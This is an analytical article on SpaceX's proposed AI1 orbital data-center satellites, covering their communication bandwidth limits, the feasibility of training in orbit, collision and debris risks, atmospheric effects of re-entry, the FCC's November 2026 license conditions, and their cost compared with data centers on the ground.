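Analyzing HD video uploads, however, would require 220 terabits per second for a single gigawatt of AI1s, more than twice the usable capacity assumed here. A million AI1s doing the same work would require about 27,000 terabits per second, over a quarter of the nominal capacity of all 100,000 planned V3 satellites.

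One weakness of these comparisons is that they use the published capacity for downloads to Starlink customers, whereas most of AI1's answers would go down to SpaceX's ground stations. The company hasn't said how much capacity it has there for AI traffic, but there is probably some to spare. When a Starlink customer watches a film, the data goes up from a ground station and down to the customer's dish, so the links down to the stations carry only what customers upload. AI1's answers would use these less busy links, while prompts and uploaded files would compete with customers' downloads for capacity on the links up from the stations.

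### Why training needs faster links

A large training run divides its work among many racks. In the simplest arrangement, each rack trains a full copy of the model on different examples. After every step, the racks average their corrections to the model so that all copies stay the same. For a model with a trillion parameters, each rack's corrections amount to about 2 terabytes, and the usual averaging method requires each rack to send about 4 terabytes and receive the same amount.

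Nvidia connects the processors inside a Vera Rubin rack with NVLink switches and uses InfiniBand or Ethernet between racks. According to Nvidia's specifications, NVLink provides 260 terabytes per second across the whole rack, counting both directions, and the network between racks provides 1.6 terabits per second for each processor, or 115 terabits per second for all 72. Starlink's current lasers reach 200 gigabits per second. Sun and colleagues report that links between satellites have reached 400 gigabits per second.

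| Connection | Speed each way | Time to send 4 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a Vera Rubin rack | 1,040 Tbit/s | 0.03 seconds |
| Between racks on the ground | 115 Tbit/s | 0.3 seconds |
| Fastest laser link in Sun and colleagues | 0.4 Tbit/s | 80 seconds |
| Current Starlink laser | 0.2 Tbit/s | 160 seconds |

If the calculations for one step take ten seconds, racks on the ground spend about 3% of their time waiting for data to be exchanged, while AI1s with one Starlink laser each would spend 94%. Using several lasers in parallel would help, but matching the ground network would take hundreds.

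Software can reduce how much the satellites need to communicate. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, each group of processors trains on its own for around 500 steps before the groups combine their results. With ten-second steps, the satellites would exchange data about every 83 minutes, and a delay of 160 seconds would slow training by only 3%. In 2024 Prime Intellect used a version of this method to train a 10-billion-parameter model on computers spread over three continents. A leading model is a hundred or more times larger, and each AI1 would have to hold a complete copy along with the data structures used in training. For a trillion parameters, that takes about 16 terabytes, and an AI1's 72 processors have roughly 21 terabytes of fast memory in total. Training of this kind might therefore just fit, but a company with access to a normal data center would have little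 reason to try it on AI1s.

Sun and colleagues give another reason to keep training on the ground, which is that the training data would have to be uploaded. This is a minor problem for text. Fifteen trillion tokens, a typical amount for training a large language model, take up about 60 terabytes, which a 10 Gbit/s link could upload in 13 hours. Their argument is much stronger for video, since a 10-petabyte collection would take three months to upload over the same link.

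### Google's formation of 81 satellites

Google proposes flying the satellites close together. The Project Suncatcher paper that reported the radiation test describes a cluster of 81 satellites with a 1 km radius at an altitude of 650 km. Neighbors would be about 100 to 200 meters apart, with the distance changing as they orbit.

The distance between satellites matters because a laser beam spreads. Over long distances, the light that reaches the receiver falls with the square of the distance, and the fast optical equipment used in ground data centers needs thousands of times more light than a typical link between distant satellites delivers. With satellites a few hundred meters apart, Google could use this equipment and run several beams side by side. In a bench test, one pair of transceivers carried 800 gigabits per second each way. Google aims for tens of terabits per second between satellites.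 At 10 terabits per second, the 4-terabyte exchange would take about 3 seconds, compared with 40 seconds at the speed of the bench test.

The bench test didn't cover keeping narrow beams on target between moving spacecraft, which is the difficult part. Google calculated that the satellites would need only modest corrections to hold their formation. The two prototypes it is building with Planet are supposed to test the laser links in orbit.

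SpaceX has published nothing similar for AI1. The Starmind page says that lasers "interconnect satellites" but doesn't mention a formation. Google's spacing would also be tight for AI1, which has a wingspan of 70 meters. Two AI1s whose centers were 100 meters apart could have only 30 meters between their wingtips, and they would have to avoid shading each other's panels.

In the sun-synchronous groups of SpaceX's sample layout, however, more than 11,000 satellites follow one another around each ring, only about 4 km apart. That distance would stay nearly constant, so neighbors could keep their lasers aimed at each other. At 4 km the same equipment might receive up to 700 times less light than at 150 meters, but far more than over the usual distances of hundreds or thousands of kilometers. A long single file is poorly suited to training, because data for a distant rack has to pass through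 all the satellites in between. Links to neighboring rings wouldn't solve this, because the rings differ in altitude by almost 2 km and their satellites would drift past one another, changing neighbors about every 24 minutes.

### Jobs for a one-rack satellite

AI1 is best suited to work that needs a lot of computing on a small amount of data, with a model that fits in one rack. Examples include chatbots, programming assistants, document analysis, and work that isn't urgent, such as summarizing an archive overnight. Sun and colleagues also recommend jobs with small inputs and heavy computation, and would keep jobs that constantly query ground-based databases on the ground.

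Some of the work in training qualifies too. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and a training program adjusts it based on the results. The attempts are ordinary inference and can run on separate racks. A company training a model could have AI1s make the attempts and send back the text, while a data center on the ground adjusted the model and periodically sent up a new version.

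The one-rack limit could become more restrictive. AI1 has about 21 terabytes of fast memory, enough to hold any model of a few trillion parameters. But Nvidia plans to link larger groups of processors with fast connections in data centers on the ground, and AI companies will design models to use them. A model that needed two racks would run badly on two AI1s joined by a Starlink-class laser.

Nvidia also wants Kyber Galaxy to process Earth observation data close to its source. According to *NVIDIA GeoNeMo Helps Developers Build Agents to Speed Geospatial Intelligence* (Casterline, 2026), turning satellite data into useful information can take hours or days, which is a serious delay during a wildfire.

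An imaging satellite would need a laser link to send its pictures to an AI1, but with a link to Starlink it could send them straight to the ground, which weakens the case for AI1 in this role. A satellite that collects 5 terabytes a day produces an average of 0.46 Gbit/s, so a thousand of them would use less than half the nominal capacity of one Starlink V3 satellite. Imaging satellites can also do simple filtering themselves, without a rack of processors. Planet already puts Nvidia's small Jetson processors on its Pelican satellites, according to Nvidia, and the European Space Agency's Φsat-2 detects clouds in its own images.

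AI1 would be more useful when a large model has to combine images from many satellites within minutes. Even then, Sun and colleagues advise against processing everything in orbit, and GeekRadar notes that researchers often want the original images to reanalyze. GeekRadar suggests judging a first flight by how quickly it turns an image into a useful answer on the ground. To justify its launch by that measure, AI1 would have to be faster than both a Jetson on the imaging satellite and a data center that receives the raw images through Starlink.

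## Collisions, debris and re-entry

AI1 would share its orbit with Starlink, rival data centers and decades of debris, all moving at more than 7 km per second. The dangers are familiar for a few thousand satellites, and SpaceX has a good record of managing them. But Starmind would be about a hundred times larger than Starlink, and half of its satellites could fly at altitudes where a dead satellite stays in orbit for centuries.

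### How one collision leads to others

Two objects in low Earth orbit typically collide at about 10 km per second. At that speed, each kilogram carries about 12 times the energy of a kilogram of TNT. In February 2009, a working Iridium communications satellite and a dead Russian satellite, Cosmos 2251, collided at an altitude of about 790 km and broke into about 2,000 pieces large enough to track.

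NASA's standard breakup model estimates the number of fragments when a collision shatters both objects:

N = 0.1 × M^0.75 × L^(−1.71)

M is the combined mass in kilograms, and L is the size in meters of the smallest fragments counted. For two satellites of 3 tons each, the formula gives about 3,500 fragments larger than 10 cm and 180,000 larger than 1 cm. Radar can track most of those larger than 10 cm. A 1 cm fragment is usually too small to track but can wreck a thruster or battery. In 1978 the NASA scientists Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais warned that fragments could eventually cause further collisions that create new fragments faster than the atmosphere removes them.

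Drag from the little air that remains at these heights slowly lowers everything in orbit and eventually removes debris. The air thins quickly with altitude, by a factor of about 60 between 585 km and 1,000 km. By NASA's rule of thumb, debris below 600 km falls within several years, debris at 800 km often takes centuries, and debris above 1,000 km can stay up for a thousand years or more.

Drag also depends on an object's area per kilogram. A dead data center satellite with its wings spread would fall quickly for its mass, but a compact metal fragment with a thirteenth of the area per kilogram would take about 13 times as long to come down, or roughly 25 years from 585 km. Debris from a collision could therefore far outlast the satellites, even at AI1's altitude.

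### SpaceX's layouts

The 998,240 satellites in SpaceX's March layout form four groups between 686 and 1,002 km, each stacked in 22 to 25 thin shells. In a letter of 29 May, SpaceX (2026) added two groups below 600 km. The table lists all six groups. SpaceX calculated the fall times for the lower two, and those for the other four are rough values scaled from its figures using the density of an average atmosphere.

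| Altitude | Tilt | Maximum number of satellites | Time for a dead satellite to fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 550–568 km | 26–32° | 99,900 | 1.2–1.6 years |
| 565–585 km | 97.7° | 99,980 | 1.5–1.9 years |
| 686–718 km | 30° | 249,750 | about 9–14 years |
| 707–744 km | 97.2° | 244,860 | about 12–20 years |
| 946–978 km | 30° | 249,750 | about 170–220 years |
| 967–1,002 km | 99.4° | 253,880 | about 200–250 years |

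The maximums add up to almost 1.2 million, so SpaceX could not fill every group under a license for one million.

Some of the groups overlap. In the March layout, two groups share the altitudes between 707 and 718 km. If the shells are evenly spaced, about 90,000 satellites in tilted orbits would cross the paths of 78,000 in near-polar orbits there. SpaceX says it can choose the tilts so that the shells keep a stable arrangement relative to one another. This would make the crossings predictable, but only for satellites that SpaceX can still steer.

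The May layout also puts two sun-synchronous orbits in each shell but doesn't specify their direction. Satellites can travel in either direction along the line between day and night. If the two orbits ran in opposite directions at the same height, their satellites would meet almost head-on, at 15 km per second. In the shell nearest to AI1's altitude, a satellite from each orbit would pass the crossing point about every 1.2 seconds, and satellites in the other orbit would have to pass through the gaps. Most of this danger would disappear if both orbits ran in the same direction.

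For its debris calculations, SpaceX used a mass of 3,000 kg and a total area of 800 square meters. The area roughly matches AI1's, but the mass is 40% more than the 2.14 tons implied by SpaceX's advertised 70 kW per ton. SpaceX may have allowed a margin or had another version in mind. If AI1 weighs 3 tons, it would provide only 50 kW per ton, and Starship could carry at most 33 at a time instead of 46.

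### What the 0.005% figure measures

Amazon argued that Starmind would crowd low Earth orbit. SpaceX replied that the system fills only 0.005% of the space between altitudes of 500 and 2,000 km, which it said Amazon would have realized with "even basic math".

In its calculation, SpaceX encloses each orbit in a ring-shaped tube 1 km across. The March layout has 1,544 orbits, and each tube has a volume of about 35,600 cubic kilometers, for a total of 55 million. The space between 500 and 2,000 km is 1.1 trillion cubic kilometers, so the tubes do occupy 0.005% of it.

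The 0.005% figure is calculated correctly, but it doesn't measure collision risk. A tube has the same volume whether it contains one satellite or 11,000, so the figure would still be 0.005% with ten million satellites in the same orbits. The total volume used in the calculation also includes a large region above 1,002 km that the layout leaves empty. Each 30-degree shell has 30 orbits at the same height, and the tubes of every pair cross at two points, which makes 870 crossings per shell.

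The collision rate for an uncontrolled object depends on how many satellites surround it, how large they are and how fast it moves past them:

collisions per year = n × A × v × t

Here n is the number of satellites per cubic kilometer, A is the area of each satellite that the object can hit, v is the relative speed, and t is the number of seconds in a year. The lower half of the March layout would put about 495,000 satellites between 686 and 744 km, or one for every 74,000 cubic kilometers. At 10 km per second, a single piece of debris in this band would pass within 1 km of a satellite about 37 times a day.

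An actual hit is much rarer. SpaceX gives the body and radiator an area of 100 square meters, which averages about 50 when seen from a random direction. A single fragment would hit some satellite's body or radiator about once every five years if no satellite dodged. But the European Space Agency estimates that about 1.2 million fragments between 1 and 10 cm orbit the Earth. If 1% of them were in this band, they would hit satellites there roughly 2,500 times a year, and few would be large enough to track and avoid. Most hits would not shatter a satellite, but some would leave it unable to steer.

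### Forty dodges per satellite

To avoid a trackable object, an operator has to predict where both the object and the satellite will be. Radars and telescopes measure the positions of debris. SpaceX's satellites determine their own positions by satellite navigation, and SpaceX publishes their predicted paths, with the uncertainty, about once an hour. When two paths come close, software calculates the chance of a collision. If the chance is too high, the satellite fires its thruster beforehand so that it passes the danger point slightly earlier, later, higher or lower. SpaceX then publishes the new path so that other operators don't steer into it.

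In *Technical Information to Supplement Schedule S*, the debris plan attached to its January application, SpaceX promises to move a satellite whenever the collision risk exceeds 1 in 100,000. The usual threshold is 1 in 10,000. SpaceX's satellites averaged about 40 collision-avoidance maneuvers each in 2025.

At that rate, a million satellites would make 40 million maneuvers a year, more than one every second. The real number could be higher because each satellite would have more neighbors. SpaceX can plan for encounters within its own fleet far ahead, and computers can handle the volume, but the risk remaining after each maneuver adds up. SpaceX aims to reduce the chance of a collision to one in a million or lower each time. If it were exactly one in a million, the fleet would average 40 collisions a year.

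The actual risk after a maneuver is probably much lower, since a well-timed burn can move a satellite kilometers from the danger. But Starlink's record can't establish that, because even a residual risk of one in a million per maneuver would most likely have produced no collision in the several hundred thousand maneuvers of 2025. The FCC's rules let an operator count the risk to a steerable satellite as zero, which is reasonable for a small constellation but may not be for a million satellites.

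### If 1% fail

Dead satellites cannot maneuver to avoid each other. If 1% of a million satellites failed in their operating orbits, there would be 10,000 that nobody could steer. That failure rate would be serious but plausible, since the FCC's goal for large constellations is successful disposal of at least 99%.

The danger from dead satellites varies greatly with altitude. Those in the lowest two groups would fall within two years, while those in the highest two would still be in orbit when the second generation of replacements retired. Treating dead satellites as randomly moving particles gives a rough collision rate for the highest two groups, which would have about 504,000 satellites. The estimate includes only collisions between bodies and radiators, and it could easily be off by a factor of two.

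| Share that fail in orbit | Dead satellites, 946–1,002 km | Collisions between them per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10,070 | 84 |
| 1% | 5,040 | 21 |
| 0.1% | 504 | 0.2 |

Each collision involves two dead satellites, so a tenfold reduction in failures would cut collisions a hundredfold. These figures cover one generation of satellites, and if the next failed at the same rate, the number of dead satellites would double and collisions would quadruple. Twenty-one full breakups a year in the upper groups would produce about 70,000 fragments larger than 10 cm, more than the estimated total in orbit today.

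Published models of smaller constellations support the concern. NASA's Orbital Debris Program Office modeled constellations of several thousand satellites in 2018 and concluded that about 99% of the satellites must be disposed of reliably to prevent serious long-term growth in debris. In 2025, Kessler and the debris researcher Hugh Lewis estimated that low Earth orbit already holds too many intact objects between 400 and 1,000 km to be stable. By their calculation, most altitudes above 520 km had also passed the point where debris would keep growing if the number of intact objects stayed constant. The results of such models depend heavily on how well operators avoid collisions and dispose of satellites, but another half million satellites near 1,000 km seem unlikely to be safe unless almost none fail.

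SpaceX's strongest evidence is Starlink's safety record. In March, SpaceX told the FCC that it had launched more than 10,000 satellites and had only one inactive satellite in orbit. Its debris plan claims a disposal success rate above 99% and reports only one event that created debris, at low speed shortly after a deployment. This is an excellent record, but the count of inactive satellites leaves out earlier failures that drag has removed, because Starlink satellites fly low. Near 1,000 km, those failures would have accumulated in orbit.

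An AI1 whose computing payload or cooling has failed can still steer as long as its thrusters, flight computer, power supply and communications work, so it is not necessarily dead in this sense. SpaceX plans redundant thrusters and intends to keep the chance that small debris prevents disposal below 1 in 10,000 over a satellite's design life, compared with the FCC's limit of 1 in 100. Across a million satellites, SpaceX's standard would permit up to 100 losses from this cause per generation, compared with 10,000 under the FCC's.

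SpaceX also calculated a 0.027% to 0.07% chance that a dead satellite will hit a large object while falling from the lower two groups, within the FCC's limit of 0.1%. But it counted only the body and radiator and left out about 700 square meters of solar panels, because its tests showed that impacts on Starlink's thin arrays create little debris. If the chance scales with area, counting the panels would raise it about eightfold, to between 0.2% and 0.6%, above the limit in all four cases SpaceX analyzed.

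Excluding the panels makes some sense because a fragment that punches through a thin film doesn't shatter the satellite. But a large object could still break off or damage a wing. Even without the panels, SpaceX's figures imply about one collision with a large object per generation if 1% of the roughly 200,000 satellites below 600 km failed. Including the panels raises that to about seven. SpaceX used NASA software that relies on a model of existing debris and does not account for the rest of Starmind.

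### Where a million satellites go when they retire

If each satellite lasts five years, SpaceX would have to dispose of about 550 a day. SpaceX reported to the FCC that it deorbited 260 Starlinks between December 2025 and May 2026, according to SatNews' *SpaceX Controlled-Deorbit Report Discloses Decommissioning of 260 Starlink Satellites Over Six Months* (2026). That is about 1.4 a day, so Starmind would require nearly 400 times that rate.

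SpaceX plans to dispose of satellites below 600 km by re-entry. It would reserve enough propellant on each for a speed change of at least 50 meters per second, which would lower a satellite from 585 km to about 495 km. Drag would then bring it down within months. The reserve also covers about 60 collision-avoidance maneuvers, far more than a satellite should need during its descent.

A re-entering satellite can injure someone if parts of it reach the ground. The FCC normally allows a casualty risk of up to 1 in 10,000 per satellite, but 200,000 re-entries a year at that limit would average 20 casualties a year. SpaceX says it will design the satellites so that no part lands with more than 15 joules, about the energy of a 1.5 kg weight dropped from one meter, and it counts the risk as zero. The 15-joule limit is harder to meet with a dense rack of cold plates and metal housings than with a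 communications satellite. In 2024, a 2.5 kg piece of a Starlink satellite landed on a farm in Saskatchewan.

The parts that don't reach the ground leave their material in the upper atmosphere. Replacing a million AI1s every five years would send 430,000 tons a year into it, or 600,000 tons if each weighs 3 tons. Leonard Schulz and Karl-Heinz Glassmeier estimated in 2021 that meteoroids bring in about 12,000 tons a year, so Starmind would add 35 to 50 times as much. Spacecraft also contain much more aluminum than meteoroids.

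Daniel Murphy and colleagues sampled the stratosphere from high-flying aircraft and reported in 2023 that about 10% of the larger sulfuric acid particles contained aluminum and other metals from spacecraft that had burned up on re-entry. In 2024, José Ferreira and colleagues calculated that a 250 kg satellite would produce about 30 kg of aluminum oxide particles as it burned up. These particles can speed up the reactions that destroy ozone.

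In 2025, Christopher Maloney and colleagues modeled the effects of releasing 10,000 tons of aluminum oxide a year. In their simulation, parts of the middle atmosphere near the poles warmed by up to 1.5 °C, and the winds circling Antarctica in the stratosphere weakened by about 10%. If AI1 produces aluminum oxide in the same proportion as Ferreira's satellite, the 200,000 satellites below 600 km would release roughly this amount. A full constellation would release at least five times as much if all of it re-entered. These figures are uncertain because AI1 may contain less aluminum and more silicon and copper. That uncertainty is a reason to measure the effects before the fleet grows.

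SpaceX told the FCC that it plans to work with the National Science Foundation and NASA on atmospheric models, time some re-entries to coincide with scientific observations, and start with far fewer satellites than the license permits. It has not said what result would make it stop.

For the higher groups, SpaceX wants the option of moving retired satellites above 2,000 km or into orbit around the sun. It argues that this avoids a second trip through the crowded lower orbits and reduces atmospheric pollution, and it suggests that someone could later recycle the hardware. Reaching 2,000 km looks practical, since it would take a speed change of about 500 to 600 meters per second, which might add 50 kg of propellant to an AI1.

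Leaving Earth's orbit with a low-thrust electric engine takes a speed change of around 7 km per second. An AI1 would need roughly 750 kg of propellant to do this, about a third of its own weight.

Disposal above 2,000 km also leaves the debris problem to later generations. SpaceX's criterion is a collision chance below 1% for each satellite over 100 years. If it sent 160,000 satellites a year there, the criterion would allow up to 1,600 of each year's group to suffer a collision within a century. *SWF Filing* (2026), from the Secure World Foundation, a research group that promotes the sustainable use of space, raised concerns about these long-lived disposal orbits, satellites that might fail on their way to a solar orbit, and crowding in sun-synchronous orbits. SpaceX promised high reliability and responsible disposal but did not specify a disposal altitude.

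### Objections from rivals, NASA and astronomers

Amazon warned of a "wall of satellites" that would block other companies' launches. SpaceX called this absurd, because it has launched more than 10,000 Starlinks without significantly limiting anyone's launch times. It also shares its satellites' paths, has moved satellites for Amazon's launches, and says the layout will leave regular gaps.

Whether those gaps are enough depends on how much space a rocket needs. Suppose a rocket travels 200 km while crossing the band between 686 and 744 km altitude. At a random moment, the layout would put about five satellites within 25 km of its path. US launch rules use that separation for working satellites unless the operator calculates the collision probability instead. The chance of at least one satellite being within 5 km of the path would be about 19%, and the chance of one being within 1 km would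 be under 1%. Rockets could therefore get through Starmind, but other companies would depend on accurate positions from SpaceX. Launches that stay below the constellation wouldn't face this problem.

Amazon's sister company Blue Origin asked the FCC to state in the license that SpaceX gains no exclusive right to any altitude. SpaceX replied that it had never claimed one. The Center for Space Environmentalism (2026) countered that tightly packed shells would shut out other operators in practice. This is a fair point, since a rival that wanted to put data centers in the same narrow band would have to fit them around SpaceX's, even if SpaceX had no exclusive right to it.

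Viasat objected to the crowding and to radio interference. SpaceX accused Viasat and Amazon of assuming unrealistic failure rates and orbits. SpaceX has the better argument on radio interference, because the radios are only a backup to the lasers. It said in its May letter that normally no satellites would be transmitting by radio. A software fault that disabled lasers across the fleet would be an exception.

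NASA wanted details of the orbits and schedule to protect its missions and launch opportunities, but it did not ask the FCC to refuse the license. It also worried that the lasers could disturb sensitive instruments and the star trackers that spacecraft use to orient themselves. SpaceX promised to share its plans and work out avoidance measures with the agency. It also said that new satellites normally spend one to three days in checkout, then 15 to 17 days climbing to their working altitude above the International Space Station. At 200,000 replacements a year, about 9,000 or more would be climbing at any time, so coordination with the station would be continuous.

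Coordination would help astronomers least, because even a perfectly steered satellite can reflect sunlight into a telescope. With the March layout, about 58,000 satellites on average would be above the horizon at any place on Earth. Higher satellites also stay in sunlight longer after dusk. SpaceX aims to keep its satellites fainter than magnitude 7, just too faint for most people to see under a dark sky, by shading them and turning them away from the ground. That would help stargazers, but large telescopes can detect objects millions of times fainter, so the satellites would still leave streaks in their images.

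The American Astronomical Society also raised concerns about heat from the computers. A radiator at 48 °C emits most strongly at a wavelength of about 9 micrometers, which passes easily through the atmosphere and falls in the range that ground-based infrared telescopes observe. SpaceX can point the radiator's faces away from the ground, but it can't make the satellite dark in infrared while it sheds 120 kW of heat. SpaceX acknowledges that no widely accepted limits on these emissions exist and says it is developing models with the National Science Foundation. The society's third concern, stray radio emissions, is weaker because the satellites would rarely transmit.

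### The license of 25 November

The FCC's Space Bureau approved part of Starmind in order DA 26-1273 and deferred the rest, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan for Up to 1 Million Orbital Compute* (2026). The order covers six altitude bands, but SpaceX can't yet use all of them.

GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026) describes the FCC's conditions for debris and disposal. The FCC accepted the debris plan for the two bands below 600 km. Before deploying in the four bands from 686 km up, SpaceX must apply to modify the license and submit a final debris plan. The FCC normally requires satellites in low Earth orbit to re-enter within five years of finishing their missions. It deferred SpaceX's request to dispose of satellites in high orbits or solar orbits instead, and SpaceX must justify any such disposal before launching the satellites concerned.

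SpaceX may use its backup radio bands, 18.8–19.3 GHz for downlinks and 28.6–29.1 GHz for uplinks, but it must not interfere with other authorized users and must accept interference from them. Twice a year, it must report how many satellites are in orbit, how many have re-entered and how often its operators acted to avoid a close approach. These reports could provide much better evidence on collision risk than the 0.005% figure, especially if they also give failures by altitude.

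The license comes with four deadlines, and a satellite counts only once it is operating in its assigned orbit.

| Deadline | Satellites in operation |
|---|---|
| 25 November 2033 | 1 |
| 25 November 2035 | 100,000 |
| 25 November 2038 | 500,000 |
| 25 November 2040 | 1,000,000 |

The FCC gave SpaceX considerably more time than usual. It usually requires operators to deploy half of a constellation within six years and the rest within nine. But after an easy first deadline, the others are very hard to meet. To go from 500,000 satellites to a million in two years, SpaceX would have to launch 250,000 a year, plus replacements.

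The lower bands have room for about 200,000 satellites, so SpaceX could meet the 2035 deadline, but not the 2038 one, without approval for the higher bands. It must get a debris plan for satellites above 600 km approved well before 2038 or give up most of the constellation.

AI1 can go ahead under the existing approval if SpaceX adjusts its orbit slightly. SpaceX has described an orbit of about 600 km, which is between the licensed bands. The nearest sun-synchronous band is 565–585 km, and filling its 99,980 places would provide about 12 GW at AI1's average power. Debris is manageable there because dead satellites re-enter within two years, though their fragments could stay in orbit longer. Debris is a much more serious objection to the satellite groups near 1,000 km, where SpaceX has yet to show how it would keep dead satellites from accumulating.

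The FCC did not carry out an environmental review. It ruled that effects on the environment and astronomy are outside its jurisdiction, according to *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*. SpaceX had argued that the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires US agencies to study the effects of major decisions, excludes activities whose effects fall entirely outside the country. Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER) disputed this in its *Reply to Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to comments* (2026). SpaceX's argument is plausible for a satellite that stays in orbit, but less convincing for hundreds of thousands of tons of material burning up each year in an atmosphere that the United States shares.

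The astronomical society said it was "disheartened and dismayed" by the decision and called on the FCC to consider astronomy because no other licensing agency does. *FCC Approves One Million Musk Satellites* (Grossman, 2026) reports that the environmental law group Earthjustice accused the FCC of failing to consider the environmental impact. Because the Space Bureau issued the order on the commission's behalf, opponents must ask the full commission to review it before they can go to court. They normally have 30 days to do so, which in this case means until late December 2026. A court challenge over the missing environmental review would face an unfavorable precedent, since a federal appeals court in 2024 upheld the FCC's decision to license second-generation Starlink satellites without one. But that case concerned 7,500 satellites, and atmospheric studies published since then give opponents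 evidence that the court did not have.

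## Cost compared with data centers on the ground

An AI1 and a data center on the ground would run much the same chips, so chip prices don't favor either one. In orbit, SpaceX avoids the electricity bill, the building and the wait for a grid connection, but it has to pay for a spacecraft and a launch, and it loses that investment when the satellite retires after perhaps five years. On SpaceX's August earnings call, Musk said he expected the computer for orbit to cost less than a normal rack, but the company plans to use the same computer on the ground, so any saving would apply there too.

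### What one AI1 saves

Running 120 kW of computers for five years takes about 5.3 million kilowatt-hours. At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, a low but realistic price for a large US user, that costs about $315,000. Cooling and power conversion at an efficient site would add about a tenth. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026) estimates that energy for a 1 GW data center costs $600 million a year, or just under 7 cents per kilowatt-hour.

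Estimates for the building vary much more. SpaceX built the first two clusters at Colossus II, one of its ground data centers, for $2.7 million per megawatt, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*. The research firm PitchBook found the figure in a draft of the prospectus, but SpaceX later removed it. At that price, a building for AI1's peak of 150 kW would cost $405,000. The industry benchmark is about four times as high, which would bring the cost to $1.6 million.

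Morningstar concludes from the $2.7 million per megawatt that SpaceX could recover its AI investment in under a month. That would follow only if the figure included processors, and it almost certainly doesn't. In the second quarter of 2026, SpaceX spent $15.8 billion on AI computing while its capacity grew by 0.4 GW, which is $39.5 million per megawatt. Some of that money went on equipment that wasn't running yet, but that can hardly explain a nearly fifteenfold gap. The benchmark also appears to exclude processors. It is four times $2.7 million, or about $11 million per megawatt, which is near the bottom of the $10 million to $40 million that Turyshev gives for power supply, cooling and buildings without processors.

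The $2.7 million may also leave out costs such as land or power plants. The $405,000 figure is best treated as a minimum that only SpaceX claims to have reached, and $1.6 million as a modest estimate for everyone else.

### What launch costs

Falcon 9's list price is about $74 million for up to 22.8 tons, or $3,250 per kilogram, according to Space Insider's *Orbital AI Infrastructure*. The often-quoted $2,700 comes from an older list price of $62 million. Even $3,250 is too low for most flights, because the rocket can lift 22.8 tons only if SpaceX doesn't recover the booster.

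But SpaceX doesn't pay its own list price. In 2020, Musk put the marginal cost of flying a reused Falcon 9 at about $15 million in the best case, which works out to under $1,000 per kilogram. For Starship, Space Insider reports industry estimates of $900 to $1,000 per kilogram and a SpaceX target of $100. Johnsen said in August that Starship is meant to cut launch costs tenfold compared with Falcon 9. If he meant the list price per kilogram, that would be $325.

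Over five years, an AI1 satellite saves $720,000 in ground costs based on SpaceX's reported building cost, or $1.94 million based on the industry benchmark. The table subtracts the cost of launching a 2.14-ton AI1 from these savings. The remainder has to cover the cost of the spacecraft.

| Launch price per kg | Launching one AI1 | Left, compared with SpaceX's own sites | Left, compared with an ordinary site |
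|---|---|---|---|
| $3,250 | $7.0 million | –$6.2 million | –$5.0 million |
| $1,000 | $2.1 million | –$1.4 million | –$0.2 million |
| $325 | $700,000 | $20,000 | $1.2 million |
| $200 | $430,000 | $290,000 | $1.5 million |
| $100 | $210,000 | $510,000 | $1.7 million |

Some published figures give a lower launch cost than this because they leave out much of the satellite's mass. Space Insider calculates that Starship could launch an H100 processor for about $1,600 at $100 per kilogram, but this counts only the 16.3 kg of server that goes with each processor. AI1 weighs about 30 kg per processor including the solar array, radiator and other parts, so the launch would cost about $3,000 at the same price per kilogram.

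SpaceX hasn't said what an AI1 costs to build. Analysts estimate that Starlink satellites cost around $1,000 per kilogram, which is very cheap for spacecraft. In the mass budget that reaches SpaceX's weight target, the parts other than the computer weigh 1,465 kg, so they would cost about $1.5 million at Starlink's price. That is almost exactly what remains of the savings over an ordinary site after paying for launch at $200 per kilogram. The spacecraft and launch together would cost 2.6 times what they save over SpaceX's own sites.

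### A five-year satellite and a twenty-year building

This calculation still favors orbit, because it charges the whole building to a single rack's five years of use, when the building can serve for 20 years or so. The usual way to compare purchases that last for different times is to convert each one into equal annual payments, as if the owner had borrowed the money. Turyshev uses the standard formula for this:

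annual share = r(1 + r)ⁿ / ((1 + r)ⁿ − 1)

In this formula, r is the interest rate and n is the number of years. At 8% interest, the owner pays 25% of the price each year for something that lasts five years and 10.2% for something that lasts 20. An ordinary building for one rack then costs $165,000 a year, and the electricity adds $63,000. At a launch price of $200 per kilogram, the spacecraft and its launch cost $474,000 a year, about twice as much as the building and electricity together. The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves out the cost of the chips.

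| Assumption | AI1, per year | Ground, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case: launch at $200/kg, five-year satellite, power at 6 cents, ordinary site | $474,000 | $228,000 |
| Launch at $1,000/kg | $904,000 | $228,000 |
| Launch at $100/kg | $421,000 | $228,000 |
| Free launch | $367,000 | $228,000 |
| Satellite lasts three years | $735,000 | $228,000 |
| Satellite lasts ten years | $282,000 | $228,000 |
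| Power at 20 cents | $474,000 | $375,000 |
| SpaceX's reported building cost | $474,000 | $104,000 |
| AI1 with today's rack and a station-type array | $1,004,000 | $228,000 |

AI1 would cost more than a data center on the ground even if Starship launches were free, so SpaceX would also have to build the spacecraft for much less. If launch cost $200 per kilogram, SpaceX would have to make the solar array, radiator and other parts for about $330 per kilogram, a third of the Starlink figure, to break even with an ordinary site. Mass production could plausibly lower costs a lot, since thin silicon panels and aluminum are cheap, but no one has made spacecraft at that price.

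A longer life narrows the cost gap as much as any other change in the table. An AI1 that lasted ten years would come fairly close to the cost of a data center on the ground, but its chips would be badly out of date by the end of that time.

Low demand would hurt AI1 slightly more than a ground site. If customers used only half the capacity, the ground operator would save roughly half its electricity costs, while SpaceX would save nothing. Excluding chips, AI1 would then cost 2.4 times as much as the ground site instead of 2.1 times.

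### How the chips change the result

Chips cost far more than the rest of a data center, so including them reduces the percentage difference in cost between orbit and the ground. SpaceX's second-quarter spending suggests up to $5.5 million for the chips and networking in 150 kW of computing, while van Berkel's lower estimates imply $2 million to $3 million. If a rack costs $5 million and lasts five years in either place, the starting case comes to $1.73 million a year in orbit and $1.48 million on the ground, which makes orbit 17% more expensive. With a $3 million rack, orbit is 25% more expensive.

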